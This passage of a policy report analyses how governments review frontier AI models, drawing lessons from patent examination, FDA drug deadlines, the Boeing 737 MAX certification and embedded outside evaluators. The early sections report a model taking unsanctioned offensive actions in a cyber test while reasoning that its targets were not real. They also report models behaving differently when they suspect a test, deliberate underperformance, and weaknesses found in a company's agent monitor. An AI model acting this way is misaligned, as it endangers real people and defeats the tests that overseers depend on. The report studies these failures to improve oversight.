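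Results for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more. Irregular found it equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 at hacking. AISI found a larger gap on The Last Ones, which Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 7 percent of the time. More runs would settle whether Sol is better on this test, and they would require computing time more than extra staff.

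AISI reported that Sol mentioned being tested at rates of 3.2 and 9 percent in two of its tests, while the evaluator Apollo Research reported a rate of 16 percent. The teams used different scenarios, so the rates depend on the test as much as on the model.

The July incident has come closest to getting a second opinion. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the original test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

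Anthropic's separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The two teams agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from the newer models recognizing a test. A regulator that heard from only one team might not have learned that the question was open.

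### What a good measure of review quality would record

The number of models reviewed says little about quality, and neither does the number of faults found, since a weak model has more faults to find. Besides the person-days spent and any serious faults that others found after release, an office could record for each review:

- the version tested and the date access began
- the computing budget, and whether scores were still rising when the test stopped
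- whether testers could read the model's reasoning and switch off its safeguards
- each serious fault, what the developer changed, and whether testers attacked the repaired version

Government tests should also record whether a model behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little information about this. Anthropic reported strong signs that the model suspected a test in 43 percent of its automated audit transcripts, but a reader can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

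An office could estimate how many faults its reviewers miss by having two teams test the same model independently. Suppose one team finds 12 faults and the other finds eight, four of which the first team also found. The second team therefore found a third of the faults on the first team's list. If it also found a third of all the model's faults, there are about 24 in total. Together the teams found 16, so about eight remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the faults that are easy to spot.

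Planting faults in a model would show more directly how much reviewers miss. In 2025 AISI ran an "auditing game", in which testers look for a problem that others have hidden, to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. A government could test its own reviewers the same way. It would ask a developer to hide several dangerous abilities in a model, then give one team five days to find them and another team 20. It could publish the difference between the two teams' results without revealing a weakness in any model on sale.

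## What deadlines and workload do to drug and patent review

Nobody has tested how the time officials get to review an AI model affects the review. Researchers have come close with American patents and drugs, for which the government has decades of decision records. There is strong evidence that patent examiners approve more applications when they have less time. The drug evidence concerns deadlines, and its most alarming results are still disputed.

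### How the Patent Office rations time

The US Patent and Trademark Office should grant a patent only if an invention is new, useful and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. An examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and compares them with the applicant's claims. Review can take years, but the examiner spends only about 19 hours on an application on average, including writing any rejection and answering the applicant's arguments.

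The law presumes that a patent application is valid. An examiner has to grant it unless they can explain in writing why it fails, so running out of time favors the applicant.

The office also cuts examiners' hours per application by 10 to 15 percent with each promotion to a higher civil service grade. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to measure how time affects decisions. They matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, to staff records for about 9,000 examiners.

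| Pay grade | Hours for an AI patent | Hours for a compound tool | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 points |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 points |

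The office granted 68 percent of the applications in the sample, so a rise of 18.6 percentage points is large. The rise appeared in all 37 fields of technology that Frakes and Wasserman examined separately, although in a few the grant rate dipped after the first promotion.

### Is it time, or seniority?

Senior examiners might grant more patents for reasons unrelated to review time. The office might promote generous examiners, or examiners might get better at recognizing good inventions. Frakes and Wasserman addressed the first possibility by comparing each examiner only with the same person at earlier grades. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical group, so a promoted examiner should not suddenly receive better inventions. Frakes and Wasserman also checked two things an examiner can't influence, the applicant's size and whether it had already filed abroad,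 and found that neither changed much with promotion.

The effect of experience was harder to separate from that of promotion. The two can be told apart because examiners at the higher grades spend different lengths of time in a grade before moving up. The rise from GS-7 to GS-14 was 18.6 points before adjusting for years of experience and 10.3 points after, so the study reports a range of 10 to 19 points.

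The pattern within each grade is stronger evidence than either number. An examiner's grant rate jumped at promotion and then tended to fall. By the ninth year at GS-14, it was more than 5 points below its level just after the promotion. It looks as though examiners learn to find good reasons for rejection, then lose some of that ability each time the office cuts their hours. If experience made them lenient, the rate should have kept climbing.

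Looser supervision could partly explain why examiners grant more patents after promotion. Examiners at the top two steps can sign decisions without a supervisor, so they might do less work because nobody checks it. But the grant rate also rose at the earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Supervisors may still have informally checked work less closely after those promotions, and Frakes and Wasserman concede that this would change the meaning of their results.

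### What hurried examiners stop doing

Rejections for obviousness, which take the longest to prepare, fell the most. An examiner needs one earlier document to show that an invention is not new, but usually has to combine several to show that it is obvious, and argue that a skilled person would have put them together. Obviousness made up about 45 percent of the grounds for rejection across the sample, and its share fell by about 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14.

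Examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, 55 percent of the prior art in each issued patent came from the examiner instead of the applicant. That share fell by 5 percentage points over the same promotions, or by 2 points after the adjustment for experience. It is a crude measure of searching, as Frakes and Wasserman say, because it covers only granted patents.

The extra patents may have been good ones, if more lenient examiners were correcting a habit of refusing good inventions. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices had granted patents for 44 percent of these inventions. The figure was 7 percentage points lower for patents issued by GS-14 examiners than for those issued by GS-7 examiners.

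On the study's highest estimate, the extra patents make up about a quarter of a GS-14 examiner's grants. To lower the average rate of success abroad by 7 percentage points, they would have to be more than 25 points less likely than the others to succeed. If their share is smaller, the gap must be wider.

The study estimates that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7. Doubling every examiner's time would lower the grant rate by an estimated 9 to 24 percentage points. The two professors put that effect at 19 points when they briefed congressional staff in 2019, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019).

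Frakes and Wasserman roughly calculate that if patent examiners had more hours, savings on lawsuits would more than cover the extra salaries. Other scholars have argued that the hours would be wasted, since most patents never matter to anyone and courts can cancel the few that do. The patent office also has a reason to underspend on quality, because anyone can see a backlog, while a wrongly granted patent may go unnoticed for years.

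### The 1992 bargain on drug review

Until 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for deciding whether to approve a new drug, and patients and manufacturers complained that it was too slow. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA would aim to finish its reviews by set deadlines.

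The act gave the FDA six months from the date of a company's application to review "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months to review the rest. In 1997 Congress cut the 12 months to ten. The agency has to meet the deadline for nine drugs out of ten. If it misses the deadline for a particular drug, that drug just stays under review. But Congress looks at the FDA's record when it renews the fees every five years, so the agency could lose tens of millions of dollars by being late too often.

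*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined how deadlines affected the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, it estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting. Under the six-month limit, the chance for priority drugs was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen by a factor of nearly 12. Drugs from before 1992 show no such peak.

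The evidence from ordinary drugs is more convincing because their deadline changed. Approvals peaked in the twelfth month when the limit was 12 months, and in the tenth after Congress shortened it to ten, although the drop after the tenth month was too small to rule out chance. It is hard to think of another reason for the peak to move by two months.

### Are drugs approved at the last minute less safe?

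In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that caused immediate controversy. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*, the study covered 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them in the last two months before the deadline. Severe safety problems later emerged in 14 percent of those 97, compared with 3 percent of the other 216.

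As an odds ratio, the usual measure in this research, the gap is about 5. (The odds are the number of drugs with a problem divided by the number without one.) The last-minute group included some notorious drugs, such as the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The FDA disputed both the data and the interpretation. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Carpenter's team rechecked its statistics and stood by the findings. Three FDA researchers then challenged the results in the same journal.

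A few errors in the data could change this result. The percentages imply about 14 problem drugs in the last-minute group and seven in the other. If four of the 14 actually belonged in the other group, the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

The 2012 paper covered 337 drugs and adjusted for disease, novelty, priority status and the company's experience. It again found a strong association between last-minute approval and later safety problems. For drugs approved at the last minute, the odds of later needing a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, were 3.3 times higher, and the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.9 times higher. Companies also discontinued particular doses of these drugs somewhat more often, but that difference could have been due to chance.

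FDA researchers Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported in *Time Enough for Safety* that the new dataset contained "several clear errors" and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they cleaned the data and added the missing factors, the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

The drug itself is one such factor. Doctors accept more risk from a drug for a grave illness, and these drugs often get priority review. A separate study by FDA officials found that drugs approved with a black-box warning were nearly four times as likely as others to get a new one later, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Difficult applications also take longer. A drug with clean trial results may win approval early, leaving the doubtful ones to pile up near the deadline. Carpenter and his colleagues tried to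 allow for this by comparing last-minute approvals with drugs the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and they still found the association.

*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, the FDA officials' study (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), found more broadly that the easily measured facts in an FDA review generally did not predict later boxed warnings or withdrawals, apart from priority status and an initial black-box warning. It concludes that reviewers might not have been able to avoid these problems with the data they had. If so, another month of review would have made no difference. But a file also contains information that is hard to measure, and a reviewer with more time might notice a problem there.

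### The rush before the holidays

The best independent evidence concerns informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, that no government set. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Almost 19 percent came in December, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also bunched at the end of each month. They rose just before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and just before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

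These regulators have no official year-end target, and the US government's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think officials are trying to finish pending work before the calendar year ends.

Drugs approved in December drew about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, in both the United States and Europe. The American estimate is less certain than the European one because it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjusting for disease and year. Reports per drug rose further when December had unusually many approvals, as one would expect if heavy workloads were making reviews worse.

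This approach avoids much of the FDA's objection. A difficult application may well be decided close to its own six-month or ten-month limit, but there is no obvious reason for it to be decided in December. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others. Drugs due for a decision in December, based on when the company applied, had no more adverse effects than the rest, so companies did not appear to be timing their weakest applications for the holidays.

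Anyone can file an adverse-event report, popular drugs attract more of them, and a report does not prove that the drug caused the harm. The December result held up when the analysis included measures of how widely Americans used each drug. It still shows only that the reports are more common, which does not establish that a reviewer missed something.

Hasty review may also cause harm even when the drug deserved approval. The FDA approves a drug at particular doses, for particular patients and with particular warnings, and a hurried reviewer can get one of these wrong. Carpenter and his colleagues suspect that label wording and risk-management plans get too little attention in the last weeks of a review.

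### When faster review is worth the harm

Rushing a drug's review may still save lives even if it makes the drug less safe. A drug that prevents 1,200 deaths a year would prevent 100 more if it arrived a month sooner. If the hurried review left a mistake on the label that caused 20 deaths a year, it would take five years to cancel that gain, and someone may well correct the mistake before then. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues more generally that strict standards deprive patients of useful treatments now and discourage companies from developing new ones.

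Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December rush leads to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. To get the lower figure, they multiply 77 December drugs by the 1,200 adverse reports that a typical drug receives, take 20 percent of the result, and count the 7.6 percent of those reports that involve a death. This assumes that the drug caused every such death, so 1,400 is far from a firm minimum. Cohen and colleagues also could not measure how many people the drugs helped. They write that rushed review might even improve public welfare if regulators are normally too cautious.

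That would be an argument for lower standards all year, though, not only in the week before Thanksgiving. Cohen and colleagues suggest capping monthly approvals, or taking a second look in January at drugs approved during a rush. Carpenter does not want to abolish deadlines either. He told the Harvard Gazette that other mechanisms might balance speed and rigor better.

The peaks in approvals are well established, and critics mainly dispute the conclusions drawn from them. It is plausible that last-minute approvals are less safe, and the December results make this more plausible, but the exact odds ratios from 2008 and 2012 are unreliable.

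### Fees as a way to pay for reviewers

The 1992 law gave the FDA a way to pay for reviewers when the legislature wouldn't, which CAISI and the AI Office still lack. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs. Its drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, although part of that growth came before the fees. The FDA receives only 100 to 150 new drug applications a year. Many of the center's staff do other work, but the contrast with CAISI is still large, because CAISI has a few dozen people for about 50 launches a year from five companies alone.

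A fee for each submission also makes income rise and fall with workload. In September 2026, when the five developers made eight launches, a fee-funded office would have earned about twice as much as in an average month. It could not have hired staff that quickly, but it could have paid contractors or saved the money for the next busy period.

IFP's $13.7 million a year for monitoring AI progress and running tests works out to roughly $265,000 per launch, and the whole $84 million version of CAISI to about $1.6 million. Either amount would be small for the companies compared with what they spend to develop a frontier model.

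But the Patent Office's fees give it a reason to grant patents when money is short. Wasserman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that examination fees cover less than half of what examinations cost. The office covers most of the difference with fees it collects only if it grants the patent. In The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, Frakes and Wasserman propose changing the fees to weaken that incentive, limiting repeat applications for the same invention, and giving examiners more time.

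The FDA's fees don't depend on approval, but they have a different flaw, because the agency is more likely to keep them if it reviews drugs quickly. An AI office would do better to charge developers a fee on submission, whatever the result and however long the review takes.

Fees would be hard to combine with voluntary testing, because a developer could avoid the bill by not submitting its model. They would suit China's filing system or the EU, where developers of the most capable models already have to notify the AI Office. But fees would not remove the pay scales and citizenship rules that have kept the AI Office from hiring the people it wants.

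### Less time, a deadline and more staff

The 1992 law gave the FDA more staff and less time at once, so comparing drugs from before and after 1992 can't separate the effect of staffing from the effect of deadlines. More staff does seem to speed up reviews. In the 2012 analysis, having 100 extra employees was associated with a roughly 10 percent higher chance of approval in any given month, but the analysis did not test whether more staff led to better decisions.

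The patent study comes closest to isolating the effect of less time per case. The earlier promotions cut the hours examiners had for each application without giving them new signing powers, and none of the promotions set a new deadline. An AI office also has less time per case when its caseload grows faster than its staff, or when its budget shrinks. The end of CAISI's temporary loan, for instance, would have cut its time per launch by about a third. The cut may have been larger in China, where monthly filings nearly tripled during 2026. If the number of reviewers stayed the same and they had no spare time to begin with, they had little more than a third as much time for each filing as before.

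Whether less time leads to more approvals depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. A patent examiner who has not documented an objection must grant the patent. British testers are in much the same position, since a company can release its model whether or not they have found a problem. In China, a service stays off the market until officials accept it, so an overworked reviewer can leave the application waiting. The patent result therefore applies more directly to Britain than to China, even though China has the more demanding procedure. However, Chinese officials face pressure from cities that boast about their filing numbers, which would push them towards approving more when short of time, as patent examiners do.

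The order in which reviewers drop checks probably carries over better to AI models. Patent examiners under pressure first dropped the arguments that they had to build slowly, piece by piece. The equivalent for a model tester is a long simulated attack, which AISI found to be the kind of test that small budgets cut short.

The 30-day window in the American executive order is the closest match for the FDA's deadline, but it is stricter in one respect. If an FDA reviewer misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market, whereas under the order the model goes to trusted partners after at most 30 days, even if testing is unfinished. Officials also have no fee income to lose, so there is less reason to expect many hurried approvals on day 29. An unfinished test is the more likely failure. The EU's deadlines apply to developers and put no comparable pressure on the AI Office.

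The plans to expand CAISI and the AI Office would add staff, as the 1992 bargain did, but they set no review deadlines, which makes them safer than the drug precedent suggests. If developers ever agree to pay fees, however, they will probably want a guaranteed decision date in return, as the drug companies did.

### Where AI models are different

A drug application can run to 100,000 pages, mostly results from trials that took years and followed a protocol fixed in advance. The FDA's reviewers check this existing evidence, while AISI's testers have to produce much of theirs and invent new tests as models outgrow the old ones. With less time, AISI's testers produce less evidence and read it less carefully. This makes their work more like that of patent examiners, who also have to search for evidence. China's filing standard, with its required topics and pass marks, is closer to a drug trial.

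Drugs also stay the same after approval, so a thorough ten-month FDA review still applies to the pill that patients take ten years later. Google, by contrast, deprecated its AI model Gemini 4 Argon after seven weeks. A delay that is short compared with the life of a drug can take up most of the life of a model, so the case for speed is stronger in AI than in medicine.

The FDA can also refuse applications, and it approves only about 60 percent of those for new drugs. The risk of refusal gives companies a strong reason to supply a complete file and answer questions promptly, which is leverage that AISI and CAISI lack.

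Faults in AI models are found faster than dangerous drug side effects, which can take years to appear. Amazon's researchers needed about three days to find the bypass in Claude Fable 5. In principle, a government could therefore learn quite soon whether its hurried reviews were worse than its careful ones.

The obstacle to a similar study of AI reviews is the number of cases it would need. If hurried reviews of AI models missed serious faults as often as the 2008 drug study suggests, in 14 percent of cases compared with 3 percent for other reviews, a researcher would need about 100 models in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At the 2026 rate, the five large American developers would take nearly four years to launch that many. China completes about 200 filings every three months, so it could run the study by spring if it recorded how long officials spent on each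 filing and which services later went wrong.

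## Handing review to outside parties

An agency that cannot hire enough reviewers can delegate reviews to outside parties. Chinese officials have reportedly sent model tests to outside agencies, and American AI companies have begun to invite private evaluators into their offices. Aviation regulators have relied on outsiders for decades, usually with good results. The main exception is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

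### Who certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new airliner meets its safety rules. American law allows it to authorize the manufacturer's employees to make many of the necessary findings. Boeing had about 1,500 of these delegates, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. If each official had 18 working days a month for the job, the office could spend about half a day a month on each delegate's work.

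The FAA used to appoint individual delegates at Boeing, who reported to the FAA. By the time of the MAX, Boeing chose the delegates and they reported to Boeing managers. The FAA also delegated more as the project went on. According to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, it first delegated to Boeing 28 of 87 certification plans, each of which sets out how the company will show that part of the aircraft meets the rules. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

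### How the software changed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing wrote software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and needed two signals, a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high g-force. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

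In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, to low speeds. Boeing removed the requirement for high g-force before the software activated, and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabilizer to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now activate the software, which could activate again after the pilots had corrected the stabilizer.

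The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. These engineers and officials had paid little attention to MCAS because Boeing had presented it as a modification of an existing system. That same month, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly.

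### Expertise, pressure and information

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had few staff, and some lacked experience. Boeing had also spread its description of MCAS across many documents, so an official could read one carefully and still not see what the whole system did.

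After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in 2020. The report found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, which gave the company a strong reason to play down anything new about the plane. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegates who responded reported potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

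In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some delegates knew of this test and did not tell the FAA.

A larger FAA staff might have noticed the redesign, but it would not have solved every problem. FAA managers overruled their own specialists on another MAX issue, the protection of the rudder cables. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

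### The defence of delegation and the 2020 reforms

In January 2020, a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that delegation was effective and that a more extensive certification process would not necessarily have produced a safer MAX. The FAA and its predecessors had used delegates since the 1920s. In the decade before the second crash, American airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights, according to the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell. That record has many causes, including better engines and training, but it would probably have been worse if the certification system had been thoroughly unsound.

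Elwell also told senators that doing all the work inside the FAA would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with that staff and money, FAA engineers would have to learn about a new design from the people who built it, who know it best.

Congress kept delegation and tightened it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 made four changes that bear on the MAX failures:

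- The FAA approves each new delegate individually.
- Manufacturers must disclose systems that can control the aircraft without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must examine the assumptions behind a critical new design feature before it delegates findings on it.
- Supervisors who interfere with a delegate's work face fines.

These changes address information and pressure more directly than a larger staff would, but some pressure remains. In 2024, a panel required by the act reported that Boeing could still retaliate against delegates through their pay or layoff ranking.

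### METR's access at Anthropic

AI companies now arrange outside reviews themselves, although no government delegated the work to them. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may publicly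 say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

A bank examiner, however, works for the government and can set off official action. METR can only publish.

METR has shown that it will criticize a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since.

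METR had much less access in some of those reviews. For Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days with the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit the text, which METR then approved. Another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

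The deeper access produced a more important report on November 5, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 138 person-days. This is about as much staff time as AISI could spend on a launch under the assumptions used earlier.

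METR could also compare Anthropic's private risk report with the public one. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version had a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. An official with only the public report would not have known that the estimate was so close to two. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

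The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a far broader right than the October categories gave it, possibly because the work had begun in August. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

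A British parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted report but did not get it. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, called the omitted information commercially sensitive in a letter of December 4 and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements that give each outside organization a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings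 of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves individual staff and decides on requests for more access. It can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can reveal which requests OpenAI refused and how redactions affected its conclusions.

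Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment.

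### Evaluators that answer to a government

The European Union allows outside experts to evaluate models but keeps the government in charge. Under the AI Act, any experts the Commission appoints for this work must be independent of AI developers. The Commission has also bought outside help before any formal evaluation. A 2025 tender called *AI Act: Technical assistance for AI safety* offered about €9 million for work on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the AI Office may have to compete with AI companies for the same firms.

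Under the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, CAISI would license private auditors. Each frontier developer would need one, but would not have to follow its recommendations, Transformer reports. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, as companies do with accountants, a strict auditor could lose business to a lenient one. To deter leniency, CAISI would have to be willing to withdraw licences.

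The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers instead, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers work under long-term government contracts that restrict outside work, so they would not depend on developers for income. They already have secure facilities and technical staff. They would assess models against the classified cyber standard, and government agencies would make the final decision.

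| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can edit or delay the report | Does a government receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR took no fee for its November report; Anthropic supplied computing | Anthropic | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | Only what METR publishes, unless Anthropic agrees to more |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI, which also approves staff | OpenAI can request redactions | Only what Transluce publishes |
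| EU-appointed experts | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | Yes |
| Licensed American auditors (draft) | Probably the developer | Probably the developer, from a licensed list | Unsettled | CAISI would oversee the auditors |
| Federal research centers (proposal) | The federal government | The Defense Department | Federal agencies | Yes |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

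### Would outside evaluators catch a change like MCAS?

METR's arrangement at Anthropic has the best chance of working. Its researchers can talk informally with engineers, and Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The FAA's certification engineers might have learned about the MCAS redesign from that sort of conversation. METR researchers also don't need Anthropic's approval for a pay rise, whereas Boeing delegates needed Boeing's.

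Outside evaluators can still feel pressure. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions, according to Bot Mutiny. One member of its team discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This is a sensible remedy, but it is hard for a small organization to apply often.

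OpenAI's arrangement could scatter information across separate reports, as happened with the MAX's paperwork. One assessor will study a training run while another studies alignment tests, and a danger may become visible only when someone combines their findings. OpenAI can do that, but an official reading the public reports may not be able to, because each report can have different gaps. The rule on employee conversations adds to the problem, because if an engineer told Apollo about a late change to a model, Apollo could not publish it without confirmation or its own proof.

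Outside evaluators can find faults even on short visits. In three weeks inside OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

The EU's experts and the American research centers avoid most of the conflicts over money and editing. They would probably know less about a model's development than someone working in the developer's office, so they need a right to see internal records and to be told about late changes. The 2020 aviation law is a useful precedent because it requires a manufacturer to volunteer critical information, and a right to ask questions helps less when nobody outside the company knows what to ask.

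Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The FAA's managers had good specialists and sometimes overruled them. A developer can ignore an outside evaluator more easily, unless a government has the evidence and the power to act on it.

### How much expertise a government has to keep

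Governments that contract out reviews still draw on the same pool of specialists. When outside audits were new, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described giving one auditor full-time engineering support, because most of the expertise in getting the best out of a model was in AI companies. Independent groups have since become far more capable, but an official who has never tested a model will struggle to tell whether an evaluator used a weak setup or left out an important experiment.

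A government could need only a few people to check outside reviews. Suppose outside evaluators spend 138 person-days on each launch by the five large American developers, which together average 4.3 launches a month. If officials spend a tenth as long checking each review, they need about 59 person-days a month. Repeating one review in ten from scratch takes another 59. Seven people, each working 18 days a month, could do both jobs. CAISI probably has enough technical staff, though seven people might not include both a biologist and a specialist in hidden misbehavior.

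Random repeats would deter careless work but would not catch it quickly. If an evaluator did ten bad reviews, there would be a 35 percent chance that none of them would be repeated. Officials could improve the odds of catching bad work by repeating more of the reviews that cover unusually capable models or come from new firms. They could also test auditors with planted faults before licensing them.

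The FAA has recently used a version of this approach. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume in alternating weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in the other weeks. This keeps the inspectors in practice and lets them compare their findings with Boeing's. An AI agency could test some models itself and leave others to outside evaluators, as long as it chose which models to test and could see the evidence behind every report.
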